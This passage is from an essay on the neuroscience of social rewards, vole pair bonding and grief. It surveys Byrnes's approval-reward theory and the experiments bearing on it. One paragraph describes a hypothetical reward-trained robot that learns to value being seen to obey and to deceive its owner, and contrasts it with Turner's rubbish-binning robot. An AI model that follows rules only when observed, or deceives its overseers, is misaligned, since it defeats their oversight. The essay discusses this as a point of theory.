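If he seems distressed (−3) and his importance is 2, she gets a reward of −6. If he were an enemy, she would get +6. If he were an acquaintance with an importance of 0.1, she would get −0.3.

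Byrnes thinks this one circuit produces both compassion and a wish to be liked. When a man makes eye contact with a woman, her circuit becomes active while he is thinking about her. If he looks pleased, she gets the reward while he is pleased with her in particular. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes therefore sorts the circuit's rewards into four kinds.

| | The other person is not thinking about her | The other person is thinking about her |
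|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: she wants him to be happy | Approval: she wants him to think well of her |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: she wants him to suffer | Provocation: she wants to pick a fight |

Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but hardly notices people across a room would get mostly approval rewards. Byrnes uses this to explain why some people care much more about being admired than about others' welfare, even though one circuit drives both.

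What a person comes to want still depends on which thought gets credit for the reward. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes imagines bringing good news to Zoe. One theory is that he wants prestige and sees her happiness as a way to get it. He prefers to say that her happiness seems good to him and that her higher opinion of him is incidental. He considers this a minor dispute, since both theories predict much the same behaviour. But his desire for Zoe to be happy is instrumental under the first theory and can be ultimate under the second.

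### Following a norm when nobody is watching

If thoughts can trigger these rewards, other people don't have to be present. Someone who realises an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment gets the reward then. People can also get a faint version by imagining that a friend is impressed. Byrnes guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day, often without noticing. When someone he respects compliments an essay of his, he feels an urge to reread it, and he eventually realised that while rereading he was imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

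Suppose the woman scrapes a parked car in an empty street and leaves a note with her phone number. If she drove away instead, she would imagine her friend's disapproval and immediately feel bad, even if she were certain he'd never find out. Byrnes compares this to the anxiety people feel when sitting on a sealed box that contains a giant spider, even when they know it can't get out. He claims only that the effect is real in the short term and possibly small, and he expects people to break some norms when they are sure of getting away with it.

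Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices it following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to want to be noticed following the rules, and to deceive its owner when that works better. If obeying in view brings a reward of 1 and obeying out of view brings 0, being seen to obey predicts the reward perfectly, so the robot learns to value being seen to obey. The woman's case differs because the thought of being seen can reward or punish her even when the street is empty.

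Turner expected his own robot, whose trainer rewards it for putting rubbish in a bin, to care about rubbish. The two predictions are compatible because Turner's trainer presses the reward button every time the robot does this. "Rubbish in the bin" and "rubbish in the bin while the trainer watches" therefore predict reward equally well, and only trials in which the trainer isn't watching could distinguish them.

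People follow rules even in private. In an online experiment reported in *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025), participants moved a circle to a red traffic light and then to a finishing line. They started with 20 money units and lost one each second. The instructions included the rule to wait for green. Participants were alone and anonymous, and jumping the light harmed nobody and carried no penalty. Waiting cost them about half of what they could have earned, yet 70% waited. Among those who first had to answer questions about what waiting would cost, 58% waited.

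The researchers also asked 158 people whether they would wait at the light if different numbers of others disapproved of jumping it. The share who would wait rose from 35% when at most a fifth disapproved to 56% when more than four-fifths did, as approval reward predicts. But 19% would wait whatever others thought, which Gächter and colleagues take as a sign of respect for the rule itself. Byrnes could reply that this respect grew out of years of imagined approval, but the experiment can't test that because it didn't measure what participants were imagining.

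### What the experiments support

Nobody has found the brain circuit that would produce these social rewards. Byrnes says he is very confident about the division into two subsystems and about short-term predictors, but he calls his account of specific social instincts speculative and at best oversimplified. As far as he knows, nobody has identified the neurons that would distinguish friends from enemies. He has also changed his mind about some of these ideas, and in June 2026 he advised readers to skip his earlier essay *Valence & Liking / Admiring*. A sympathetic article in the magazine Asterisk describes the details of his theory as far from validated.

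The best evidence that a reward can depend on something learned comes from songbirds. According to Asterisk, a young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note is closer to or further from the remembered song. No outside event delivers this reward, so the bird's brain must compute it from memory. The corrections stop when the bird sings to a mate. The songbird evidence shows that brains can build the general kind of reward that Byrnes's account needs, but not that people have the particular ones he describes.

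Rats will free a trapped rat, but only if they are on friendly terms with it, according to a 2014 study that Byrnes cites. He admits that the rescuers may not be representing the trapped rat's feelings at all. For example, a freed rat might make a happy squeak that other rats find rewarding from birth.

In people, the evidence comes mostly from brain scans. *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum* (2008) reports that, in 19 people, gaining a good reputation activated parts of the striatum that overlapped with those that responded to money. To study how approval affects choices, the same group (Izuma, Saito and Sadato) scanned 23 people for *Processing of the Incentive for Social Approval in the Ventral Striatum* (2009). Each person decided 156 times whether to give 500 yen (about five dollars) to a charity or keep it, and one randomly chosen decision was carried out.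 In half of the sessions, participants believed that two people were watching them by video, but they were seeing a recording of actors.

Participants gave more often when they thought someone was watching. Before they chose, activity in the lower part of the striatum was especially high when they were about to give in front of observers or keep the money unobserved. This suggests that the brain weighs approval and money on a common scale. However, the analysis left out five people who almost always made the same choice, and some of them may have cared least about being watched.

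Other studies tested whether people find it rewarding when someone else gains. Izuma and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment with anonymous donors, in which the striatum responded more when a charity was going to receive more money, even if the donors had no choice about the transfer. But in *Neural reward related-reactions to monetary gains for self and charity*, Spaans, Peters and Crone (2020) studied 160 people aged 11 to 21 and found that the nucleus accumbens responded when participants won money for themselves, or for themselves and a charity together, but not when the charity won at their expense. Even so, participants whose striatum responded more to the charity's gains later gave more.

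The review *The role of the striatum in social behavior* reports that the striatum responds more when people share winnings with a close friend than with a stranger, and least when they share with a computer. This fits the idea that sympathy depends on who the other person is. In a study described in *Seven computations of the social brain*, participants' striatum responded when someone took their advice and when that advice won the other person money. The second response could be sympathy, approval or both.

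None of these scans shows that the rewards are innate. Money also activates the striatum, and nobody is born wanting money. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* argues instead that empathy arises by itself in a brain that learns to predict reward. For example, the woman has learned that burning her own hand is bad, so seeing her friend burn his might seem bad because the two events are alike. Byrnes objects that this reaction should fade like the fear of the unseen spider, since her friend's burns don't hurt her. His argument is good against an explanation based on resemblance alone, but it is weaker if being kind also tends to bring her other rewards.

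### Does approval explain too much?

Byrnes uses approval reward to explain status-seeking, fashion, pride and honesty. He also applies it to rebels, who he thinks follow the norms of people they admire more. The explanation seems hard to disprove if obeying a norm and defying it both count as evidence for it.

The theory makes some riskier predictions. Because arousal multiplies both social rewards, people with unusually low arousal should feel normal hunger but little sympathy or need for approval. Byrnes thinks this describes many sociopaths. He also predicts that thrill-seekers will tend to care more about status, relative to compassion, than other people do, but he hasn't checked this. Looking for the proposed neurons would be a much better test.

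A reader of *Social drives 2* pointed out another gap. Approval can explain why people punish dishonesty only if others already see the punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty. Byrnes replied that punishment begins with ordinary conflicts, such as two sisters fighting over pizza or sushi. Everyone learns from these conflicts that people get angry about things they think are bad, so they can later show anger to impress a friend who shares their values. This is only a partial answer, because he hasn't worked out how such conflicts turn a friend into an enemy.

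### Wanting praise and wanting to deserve it

Even if the theory is right, approval might make people care about how others see them instead of caring about other people. Byrnes accepts that approval also produces flattery, lying and fights over credit.

Adam Smith argued in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, first published in 1759, that people want to be praiseworthy as well as praised, and that praise they know they don't deserve gives them little satisfaction. For example, he thought a woman who wears make-up should take little pride in compliments on her complexion. He also argued that people judge themselves by imagining an impartial spectator who knows what they did and why.

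Suppose the woman's friend thanks her for arranging his lift to the hospital, when a neighbour arranged it. If she wants only his praise, she should enjoy his thanks anyway. Approval reward can explain why she might not, because she can imagine her friend learning the truth. An imagined observer who knows everything is hard to fool, so wanting to please such an observer is close to wanting to deserve praise.

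But Smith thought that the love of praiseworthiness doesn't come entirely from the love of praise. His spectator is also impartial, whereas the observers in Byrnes's theory are people that a person likes or looks up to. Byrnes notes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. Someone whose friends admire cruelty could therefore feel proud of their cruelty even when alone. The theory explains how a standard can influence someone in private better than it explains why the standard should include concern for others.

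### People who are easy to ignore

Sympathy has to provide that concern, and it is unreliable. It does nothing for people who never come to mind, and little for those who seem unimportant. This may partly explain why people neglect suffering far away. Sympathy also responds only to how someone seems to be doing, so the woman could feel better by persuading herself that her friend is fine. This is a mild form of wireheading, because it increases her reward without improving his life.

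Sympathy can even drive people away from those they care about. If someone's friend had dementia and seemed miserable at every visit, each visit would be punishing, and staying away and thinking about something else would bring relief. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone pays attention to a suffering friend than that people look away. To explain why people do pay attention, he suggests that they also want to be seen as compassionate, that anxiety keeps drawing their attention back, and that love and a general interest in people involve separate drives.

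Sympathy for someone's feelings is different from wanting what they want. By itself, sympathy would give a woman a reason to slip a happiness drug into her friend's drink or put him in an experience machine against his will. Byrnes thinks the reward people get from approval usually prevents this, because they imagine how others would react. She might also hold back because she wants her friend to live the life he has chosen, but sympathy for his feelings can't explain that desire by itself.

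The formula also doesn't explain why she wants this particular friend. If her brain treated another man as equally friendly and equally important, that man's happiness would reward her as much as her friend's does.

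## How prairie voles and people bond with one particular partner

Wanting company doesn't fully explain the woman's attachment to one man, because almost anyone could provide company. Biologists have looked for an explanation mainly by studying the prairie vole, a small North American rodent. Prairie voles live in pairs and raise their young together, and in the wild they seldom replace a lost mate. Fewer than a tenth of mammal species form pairs like this. The closely related meadow vole doesn't, so researchers can compare the two.

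### The partner preference test

A pair bond is a lasting, selective attachment to one mate. To measure how selective it is, researchers let a vole choose between her partner and a stranger. In the usual test, described in *Dopamine D2 Receptors in the Nucleus Accumbens Are Important for Social Attachment* (Gingrich, Liu and colleagues, 2000), hollow tubes connect a central cage to two identical outer cages. One outer cage holds the female's partner and the other holds a male she has never met, both loosely tethered. She wanders freely for three hours while a camera records whom she sits beside.

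Gingrich and colleagues counted a female vole as having a partner preference if she spent at least ten minutes in contact with either her partner or a stranger, and more than twice as long with her partner as with the stranger. A vole that wanted only warmth or company would have no reason to favour her partner.

In earlier experiments, females reliably showed this preference after 24 hours of mating, but not after six hours with a male they did not mate with. Researchers could therefore test what mating adds by blocking one of its effects to see whether the bond failed to form, or by producing that effect artificially to see whether a bond formed without mating.

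### Dopamine while the bond forms

Mating raises dopamine levels. Gingrich and colleagues sampled fluid from the nucleus accumbens of female voles as they met a male. In the five that mated, dopamine rose by 51% in the first 15 minutes. In five that were not in heat and did not mate, it rose by about 18%, which was not statistically significant.

Cells respond to dopamine through two families of receptors, D1-type and D2-type. The group injected a drug that blocks D2-type receptors into the accumbens at the beginning and midpoint of 24 hours of mating. Only 4 of the 10 females given the drug later preferred their partner, compared with 8 of the 9 given a harmless fluid. The drug did not change how often they mated or how much they moved during the test. Injecting it into part of the frontal cortex made little difference.

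The group then gave other females a drug that activates D2-type receptors and housed each one with a male for six hours without mating. At the two higher doses, the females came to prefer that male. The drug had not simply made them more sociable, because that should have increased their time with the stranger too. The artificial signal made them prefer a particular male, apparently because he was there when it arrived. We would expect this if the brain assigns credit for a reward to whatever is present, whether or not it caused the reward.

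The Rescorla–Wagner formula, which explains blocking, may also explain how this value becomes specific to one male. He has features that all males share and a scent that only he has. Suppose his company brings a reward of 1 and the female learns equally fast about the shared features and the scent. If she has met no other males, the shared features and the scent each end up with a value of 0.5, so he is worth 1 to her and a stranger is worth 0.5. If she also meets strangers and gets no reward from them, the shared features gradually lose their value and his scent gains it, until he is worth 1 and a stranger is worth 0.

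Ordinary reward learning can therefore produce a preference for one individual, but in this example it never gives a stranger negative value. Bonded voles often attack strangers, so something else must be involved.

### Why bonded males attack strangers

In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine differentially mediates the formation and maintenance* (2006), Aragona, Liu and colleagues found that in males, activating D2-type receptors again produced a preference without mating, but only when the activated receptors were in the front part of the shell, the outer region of the accumbens. Males given a drug that activates D1-type receptors before spending 24 hours with a female formed no preference for her, although they mated about as often as other males.

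The D1-type receptors seem to become important later. After two weeks with a female who became pregnant, males had about 60% more of these receptors in the accumbens than males housed with their brothers. Males that had mated for only a day showed no clear increase, although a day is long enough for a preference to form.

The group then put a female into each male's home cage for six minutes. Unbonded males approached and sniffed her. Bonded males huddled with their own partner but attacked unfamiliar females. A drug that blocked D1-type receptors in the accumbens stopped these attacks, but one that blocked D2-type receptors did not.

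Aragona and colleagues suggest that meeting a stranger releases dopamine, which acts on the additional D1-type receptors and prevents a second bond. They conclude that the increase in these receptors in the accumbens makes the bond last. Their results show more directly that bonded males need D1-type receptors to reject strangers. Two of the seven bonded males had no more of these receptors than unbonded males. The researchers also didn't test whether blocking the receptors would let a bonded male form a second bond.

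Male meadow voles can become more sociable without becoming attached to a particular partner. They usually avoid company, and they have more D1-type dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens than male prairie voles. When researchers blocked these receptors, the males spent more time beside females but did not significantly prefer the female they had lived with.

### Blocking dopamine in an established bond

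If a bonded vole stays with her partner for the dopamine release he triggers in her, blocking her dopamine receptors should make her lose interest in him. Pierce, Protter and colleagues tested this in *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects the selective nature of pair bonds* (2024). They gave bonded voles a drug that blocked either D1-type or D2-type receptors throughout the body, then observed them during the first hour of a partner preference test, when drug levels were highest. Voles given the D1 blocker preferred their partner as much as they did without it. Voles given the D2 blocker preferred their partner somewhat more, though they also moved around less.

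Sitting beside a partner takes little effort, so the group also made females work for access. In one task, one lever opened a door to the partner and another opened a door to an unfamiliar vole. In a second, females had to climb over a mesh barrier to reach their partner. The D1 blocker made females press both levers less and try to climb the barrier less often. The D2 blocker changed neither behavior. Sluggishness can't explain the D1 blocker's effect, because voles given it had moved around more than usual in the preference test.

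Without drugs, the females pressed the lever as often for a stranger as for their partner. But once the door opened, they sniffed their partner and huddled with him more often, while they tended to investigate a stranger without touching him. So a vole may press a lever to reach an animal she doesn't want to huddle with. Pierce and colleagues suggest that a stranger might interest her as a possible mate or as a threat.

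The group next measured dopamine in 11 females, using an optical fibre in the accumbens and a protein that glows when dopamine binds to it. A female released more dopamine when she pressed the lever for her partner, and when his door opened, than at the same moments with a stranger. Sniffing and huddling with the partner also released more. Pressing for food released less dopamine than pressing for the partner and about as much as pressing for a stranger.

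These results only partly match the temporal-difference rule. Each lever led to only one of the animals, so the difference should have appeared in a well-trained vole as soon as the lever came out, but it appeared only when she pressed. Perhaps the vole wasn't yet sure that she would press, or perhaps 11 voles were too few to reveal an earlier difference.

Finally, the researchers separated the pairs for four weeks and repeated the lever task once.

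| Measure | Before separation | After four weeks apart |
|---|---|---|
| Lever presses | About equal for partner and stranger | Fewer overall, still about equal |
| Dopamine at the lever press and door opening | Greater for the partner | No clear difference |
| Dopamine while sniffing or huddling | Greater with the partner | No clear difference |
| Number of times they sniffed or huddled | More with the partner | Still more with the partner |

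The dopamine difference disappeared mainly because the females now released less dopamine for their partners at several points in the task. Release for strangers didn't change, so a fading sensor is an unlikely explanation. The females evidently still recognised their partners. But the study had no comparison group of pairs that stayed together for those four weeks, so the passage of time might have contributed. Only a few animals huddled during the final test, so the huddling comparison is particularly uncertain.

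The most natural interpretation is that dopamine helps to build the bond and drives a vole's efforts to reach other voles, while her preference for her partner can persist without that signalling. However, each drug blocked only one type of receptor, so dopamine could still act through the other. An hour may also have been too short to show an effect. Under the temporal-difference rule, dopamine changes stored values, so a vole could keep acting on a value she had learned weeks earlier.

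Even so, the result counts against the idea that the vole wants her partner for the dopamine signal. She might have started the test with an outdated expectation, as Dickinson did with the watermelon, but she had an hour to discover that her partner no longer had the usual effect. But she might still want him for pleasure, since suppressing dopamine in rats doesn't reduce their liking reactions to sugar.

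### When the partner begins to stand out

Pierce's females had already bonded, so the experiment couldn't show when their dopamine response to a partner became distinctive. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Different roles of D1/D2 medium spiny neurons in the nucleus accumbens*, tracked this change in male mandarin voles, a monogamous species from China. After three days with a female, males released as much dopamine when sniffing an unknown female as when sniffing their partner. After seven days, by which time the males as a group preferred their partners, they released more when sniffing their partner.

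Familiarity alone probably doesn't explain the change. The group also tested males with a male cagemate and an unknown male, and found no difference in dopamine after three or seven days. Eating carrot released similar amounts of dopamine at both times, so the sensor had not simply become more sensitive. But the main comparison included only seven males, and because the measurements were several days apart, it is impossible to tell whether the preference or the dopamine difference came first.

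Zhang and colleagues also used a drug to switch accumbens cells on or off while the males lived with their partners. Switching off cells with D2-type receptors produced a partner preference after only three days, while switching them on prevented it even after seven days. This fits the earlier drug experiments, because dopamine tends to quiet these cells. Switching on cells with D1-type receptors also prevented a preference. The cells tested all send signals to the neighbouring ventral pallidum, so other accumbens cells may behave differently.

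### Voles without oxytocin receptors

Oxytocin is a hormone that causes contractions during labour and releases milk during nursing, and it also acts in the brain. Prairie voles have many more oxytocin receptors in the accumbens than related species that don't form pairs. *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment* (Berendzen and Manoli, 2022) reviews the classic experiments on oxytocin's role in bonding. Blocking oxytocin's effects in adult voles disrupted bonding, while giving voles extra oxytocin led them to bond under conditions where they usually don't. Using viruses to lower or raise the number of receptors in particular brain regions had similar effects. These results suggested that voles needed oxytocin to bond.

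Berendzen, Manoli and their colleagues then used gene editing to breed prairie voles that had no working oxytocin receptors from conception. After a week with a mate, these voles still preferred their partner. The group published the finding in full in 2023.

The findings may conflict because the drugs in the earlier studies also affected other receptors. But this can't easily explain the virus experiments, which changed the oxytocin receptor itself. Berendzen and Manoli also suggest that a brain developing without the receptor may compensate. In zebrafish, reducing the activity of certain genes causes severe blood vessel defects, but fish that never had those genes look normal because other genes become more active. A vole that never had the receptor might similarly develop another way to bond, so the receptor could still be important for bonding in ordinary adults.

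Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, looked for effects earlier in the relationship. They recorded the overall activity of accumbens cells, rather than dopamine, while voles with and without the oxytocin receptor met a mate, lived with it and later encountered strangers.

Females without the receptor sniffed a new male less and spent less time beside him, and their accumbens responded less when they sniffed his hindquarters. But after six hours together, they preferred him to a stranger as clearly as ordinary females did, and their accumbens responded to him normally. They were also less likely than ordinary females to enter the stranger's cage. The receptor therefore seems to help a female approach unfamiliar males, including her future partner, more than it helps her prefer that partner afterwards. Six hours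 was long enough in this experiment, but Gingrich's females had needed mating or a drug, so the time a bond takes to form evidently depends on the conditions.

Males without the receptor were friendlier than ordinary males at the first meeting. After five days, all 10 ordinary males preferred their partner, but only 5 of the 9 males without the receptor clearly did. Three of the other four strongly preferred the stranger. In these three, the accumbens responded about equally to both females, while in ordinary males it responded more strongly to the partner.

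Males' behavior and brain activity in the first half hour also seemed to predict which of them would later prefer the stranger. These males spent more of their contact time sitting beside their new partner and less sniffing her hindquarters, and their accumbens responded more strongly when they did sniff her. This is surprising if a bond simply grows with the reward of being together. Since voles identify one another by smell, perhaps a male who sits beside a female without sniffing her much learns that company is pleasant but doesn't link the pleasure to her in particular. But the comparison included only three males of each kind, and the researchers advise caution.

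Long and colleagues conclude that oxytocin speeds up bonding and makes its outcome more consistent, but isn't necessary for it. This would explain the results of both the drug experiments and the gene-editing experiments.

### Romantic partners and friends in the human brain

In people, researchers can compare a partner with a close friend instead of a stranger. In *Reduced neural specificity for a romantic partner in the nucleus accumbens* (2025), Fujisaki, Ueda and colleagues scanned 47 heterosexual men aged 20 to 26 who had been with their girlfriends for 3 months to almost 7 years. On each trial, a man saw the face of his girlfriend, a female friend or a male friend, then had to press a button as soon as a white square appeared. If he was fast enough, he saw a short video of that person smiling and making a friendly gesture, such as a wave. If not, the person in the video had a neutral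 expression.

The men responded fastest for their girlfriends. The researchers compared brain activity during the wait for the square. The overall level of activity in the accumbens did not differ significantly between the girlfriend and the female friend, but its pattern across small regions of the scan did. Given a pattern from each, a computer program could tell which was which about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The pattern for the female friend was also more like the one for the male friend than the one for the girlfriend. Of the three parts of the striatum the researchers examined, only the accumbens showed this last result.

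This suggests that the accumbens responds differently to a girlfriend than to a female friend, but it doesn't show that the difference is romantic. Over the previous 30 days, the men had been in touch with their girlfriends by phone or social media on an average of 28 days, with their male friends on 10 and with their female friends on 4. The program also couldn't reliably distinguish the girlfriend from the male friend using accumbens activity, although it did better for men who contacted their girlfriends much more often than their male friends. The accumbens may respond partly to how close two people are, whatever their relationship.

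The program was worse at distinguishing the girlfriend from the female friend in men who had been in their relationships longer (a correlation of −0.39). Fujisaki and colleagues relate this to how passionate love often becomes more like friendship. But the correlation was about as strong after they accounted for the men's own ratings of passion, intimacy and commitment, so fading passion, at least as the questionnaire measured it, doesn't explain the result. The analysis was exploratory, and each man was scanned only once, so men in long relationships may have differed from the others from the start.

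This result is hard to compare with Pierce's finding that, after separation, partners no longer raised dopamine more than strangers did. The voles had been apart for four weeks, while the men's relationships were continuing. The vole experiment also measured dopamine in females and compared a mate with a stranger, while the human study measured changes in blood oxygen in men and compared a girlfriend with a friend. Both studies give reason not to use the accumbens to measure attachment, because the separated voles still huddled more with their partners and the men in longer relationships had not left their girlfriends.

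The woman and her friend are also not mates. Zhang's male voles showed no special dopamine response to their male cagemates, so the mechanism in voles may not extend to friendship. But people seem to have other selective bonds that involve the same brain regions. *The Neurobiology of Love and Pair Bonding from Human and Animal Perspectives* (Blumenthal and Young, 2023) reports that mothers' and fathers' dopamine systems are activated by pictures of their own children but not by pictures of other children.

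### Attachment to an individual or to a set of cues

According to Blumenthal and Young, bonds form when oxytocin and dopamine link the brain's representation of a partner's sensory cues to the reward of courtship and mating. They trace the origins of this process to the bond between mothers and their young. Rodent mothers generally care for any pup they encounter, probably because young pups stay in the nest, so mothers rarely need to tell them apart. Lambs, however, can walk soon after birth and mix with the flock. A ewe learns the smell of her own lamb within 30 minutes and refuses to nurse others.

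The ewe would presumably nurse another lamb if it smelled exactly like hers, but this would show only that she recognises her lamb by smell, not that she wants the smell itself. The woman recognises her friend by his face and voice, and a good enough impostor could fool her too. If she found out, she would want to know where her friend was. Many of the children who refused copies of their favourite objects seem to have been similarly attached to the originals.

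The partner preference test can't show whether a female vole cares about more than cues, because her partner and his scent are always in the same cage. An experimenter could put the partner's scent on a stranger, but if she sat beside the stranger, she might have mistaken him for her partner or might want only the scent. It would be better to let her discover that he was a stranger, perhaps from his behavior, and see whether she then searched for her partner. To search for her partner, she would need a world-model in which he still exists when she can't smell him. Her memory of him after four weeks apart is weak evidence that she has one, because she might have remembered only his scent.

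People can also value someone's qualities, which makes their bonds harder to explain. The woman likes her friend's jokes and the way he listens. If her brain had given all the credit to these qualities, she should be willing to exchange him for a funnier man who listens better. Gingrich's drug experiment suggests how an attachment can avoid this. The females didn't prefer their partner for being better than the stranger in the other cage, since the only systematic difference between the two males was that the partner had been with the female while the drug was acting.

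## What separation and grief show about attachment

Suppose the woman's friend dies. His death ends the rewards of his company but doesn't directly change what she has learned to want, so her reaction can help distinguish the accounts.

If a woman wanted a man only for the pleasure he gave her, then after losing him she should be unhappy until she finds an equally good source of pleasure. She has no reason to long for him once she knows he can't provide any more. If his value to her is a running estimate of reward, it should fade as reminders of him keep leading to no reward, and a new friend who brings the same rewards should come to matter as much. If she wants this particular man, she should still want him after the rewards stop, search or long for him, and find that even very good company doesn't replace him.

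These predictions overlap. Her attachment could last a long time even if his value to her only tracks reward, because extinction can be slow. A desire for him in particular could also fade if it needs reward to sustain it. Whether she accepts a substitute is therefore more informative than how long she grieves.

### Voles that lose a partner

In experiments on prairie voles, researchers usually move the partner to another room, so the results are about separation and not death. *Interactions between the κ opioid system, corticotropin-releasing hormone and oxytocin* (Bales and Rogers, 2022) collects studies in which males had more of the stress hormone corticosterone after three to five days without their partners. When researchers put these males in water, they float more and struggle less, which researchers call passive coping and compare to depression.

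A general lack of company doesn't explain these changes. Dashti and Goncalves (2026), in *On the nature of grief*, describe an experiment by Oliver Bosch and colleagues in which males separated from a brother showed neither change. The bond also matters. About 30% of males that live with a female never come to prefer her. Losing a partner made males that had preferred her more anxious and more sensitive to pain, but it had neither effect on males that had not.

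Bosch's group traced the passive coping to the shell of the nucleus accumbens. Losing a partner activates receptors for corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF), a chemical that helps start the body's stress response. These receptors sit on nerve fibres that carry oxytocin to the shell, and activating them makes the fibres release less oxytocin. When the group infused oxytocin into the shell, separated males behaved normally again. Reducing the number of oxytocin receptors there made males that still lived with their partners behave as if they had been separated. So the state that normally follows a loss can occur without one, much as a drug can raise dopamine without any natural reward.

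The group also found that blocking CRF receptors during the separation prevented the passive coping but left the males' preference for their partner intact. Blumenthal and Young suggest that distress helps to maintain a bond because returning to the partner ends the distress. If a male wanted only relief, he should have had little reason to choose his partner once the drug had removed his distress. However, passive coping is only an indirect sign of distress, and he might also have kept choosing her because of value he had learned earlier.

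Separated males also seem to search for their partners. Vitale and colleagues found that they investigated their partner's scent more than did males that had lost a male cagemate, still had their partner or had never had a partner. The separated males showed no extra interest in a stranger's scent. But a male that only liked his partner's smell might do the same.

Other species provide better evidence about whether substitutes can replace a lost partner. When researchers separated zebra finches from their mates, the birds' levels of corticosterone, a stress hormone, rose even if they had companions of their own sex. The levels returned to normal within 48 hours when the finches were reunited with their mates, but not when they were given a new bird of the opposite sex. Titi monkeys also form pairs and show a stress response when they lose their mate, and Bales and Rogers report that other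 familiar animals don't reduce it.

In 22 female baboons that had lost a close relative, stress hormones rose for about a month. Over three months, their average number of grooming partners grew from 1.86 to 3.79. The baboons may have found substitutes for the lost relative, as the reward account predicts, but a baboon that missed her sister in particular might also seek comfort from others.

### How soon a vole can bond again

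Male prairie voles can form a new bond four weeks after losing a partner, but not after two. In the wild, they stay at a burrow for an average of 17 days before finding another mate. Their preference for the old partner often persists even once they can form a new bond. *Prolonged partner separation erodes nucleus accumbens transcriptional signatures of pair bonding* (Sadino, Bradeen and colleagues, 2023) found that males still preferred their partner after four weeks apart. *Partner separation rescues pair bond-induced decreases in hypothalamic oxytocin neural densities* (Fricker, Roshko and colleagues, 2023) found the same in both sexes after 30 days, with no detectable weakening.

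| Time apart | Corticosterone | Brain changes that came with the bond | Prefers the old partner | Can form a new bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 days | Raised | Gene activity in the accumbens largely unchanged | Yes | No |
| 2 weeks | Raised | – | Yes | No |
| About 4 weeks | Raised | Gene activity largely reverted, oxytocin cells back to the unbonded level | Yes in two studies, no in one | Yes |

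Sadino and colleagues think the study that found no preference after four weeks may have differed because its males had lived with their partners for less time. Fricker and colleagues counted oxytocin cells in part of the hypothalamus and found an average of 162 in bonded voles, 216 in separated voles and 220 in voles living with a sibling. After four weeks, Pierce's females also no longer released extra dopamine for their partners. So a vole's preference can outlast several of the brain changes that accompanied the bond.

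Voles eventually accept replacements. Fricker and colleagues cite a study in which males bonded with a new female ten times in a row. This fits the idea that value tracks reward, but a new bond doesn't always erase the old one. Zebra finches that could neither see nor hear their mates formed new pairs almost immediately, yet all 12 original pairs in one experiment reunited when given the chance. Budgerigars that had spent equal time with two mates, however, preferred the more recent one.

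Only some of these results extend to animals that aren't mates. Sadino and colleagues found that males' preference for a brother also lasted through four weeks apart, but the males in Bosch's study showed no passive coping after losing a brother.

### Reward regions in grieving people

In *Craving love?* (2008), O'Connor, Wellisch and colleagues scanned the brains of 23 women who had lost a mother or sister to breast cancer in the past five years. Eleven of the women, but not the other 12, had complicated grief (now called prolonged grief disorder), in which intense yearning doesn't ease. Each woman provided a photograph of her relative and described the death, and the researchers picked 15 words from her description. In the scanner, she saw pictures of her relative or a stranger, each combined with one of these words or a neutral word.

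The researchers compared brain activity for grief words and neutral words. Only a small cluster in the accumbens showed a larger difference in women with complicated grief than in the other women. Across all 23 women, activity in this cluster correlated with how much they said they yearned for their relative (r = 0.42), but not with the time since the death or with general mood.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because yearning is part of the definition of complicated grief, so a cluster that distinguished the two groups was likely to correlate with yearning too. The relative's photograph produced no more accumbens activity than the stranger's over the whole session. The researchers suspected the women had got used to the photograph, so they analysed the first third of the trials separately. They found a difference between the groups in those trials, but on the other side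 of the brain.

The pseudonymous blogger Neurocritic objects in *Is Mourning Rewarding? (revisited)* (2019) that accumbens activity doesn't show that grief is rewarding, because the region may also be involved in pain, stress and fear. O'Connor and colleagues compare the response to an addict's craving, which can be distressing, and don't claim that the women found their memories satisfying.

Nobody seems to have reproduced the 2008 result directly, and the philosophers Ratcliffe and Fernandez Velasco (2024) also report in *The nature of grief* that it has not been replicated. McConnell, Killgore and O'Connor (2018), in *Yearning predicts subgenual anterior cingulate activity in bereaved individuals*, showed 25 older adults photographs of their spouses. Nine had complicated grief, seven had lost a spouse without developing it, and nine still had a living spouse. Brain activity did not differ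 significantly between the groups, but with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a real difference. In a follow-up analysis, greater yearning went with more activity in a different region, which researchers have linked to depression.

A February 2026 review by Richard Bryant and colleagues is more favourable to the reward account. According to Neuroscience News' *Why Some Brains Are Biologically Unable to Process Loss*, the review concludes that studies have repeatedly linked prolonged grief to changes in reward-related circuits, including the accumbens. But the studies are often small and hard to compare, some of the same changes appear in depression, and it is unclear whether the changes cause prolonged grief or result from it. "Reward-related circuits" is also a broad category, so studies that all find changes in these circuits may not all find them in the accumbens.

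Hwang, Blair and colleagues (2026) are running a larger study, described in *Emotion regulation in prolonged grief disorder in later life*. By August 2025, they had enrolled 103 recently bereaved adults and 40 others. They scan each person twice, a year apart, which could show how brain activity changes as people recover. But during the scans, participants match faces and shapes, practise stopping a response, or rest. They don't see reminders of the person who died, so the study can't directly test the 2008 result.

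Even a successful replication wouldn't reveal what bereaved people want. If Schroeder is right that desiring something means treating it as a reward, reward regions should respond whether a woman wants her mother back or only the comfort her mother gave her.

### Learning that someone is gone

O'Connor and Saren Seeley proposed in 2022 that grieving is a form of learning. On their account, a bereaved person has two conflicting kinds of knowledge. A woman whose friend has died remembers the phone call and the funeral, so she knows that he is dead. But her attachment still represents him as lasting and findable. The assumption was useful while he was alive, because loved ones are often out of sight and usually come back. Thirty years of reunions confirmed it, so one memory of a funeral doesn't immediately overturn it.

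She therefore keeps expecting him, and each disappointment weakens the expectation a little. Suppose he used to phone on Sundays, and each Sunday without a call weakens her expectation of one by 5%. After about 14 weeks, it will be half as strong. If her expectation of seeing him on her birthday also weakens by 5% each time he is absent, halving it will take about 14 years. This would help to explain why grief can return sharply on an anniversary, long after ordinary days have become easier.

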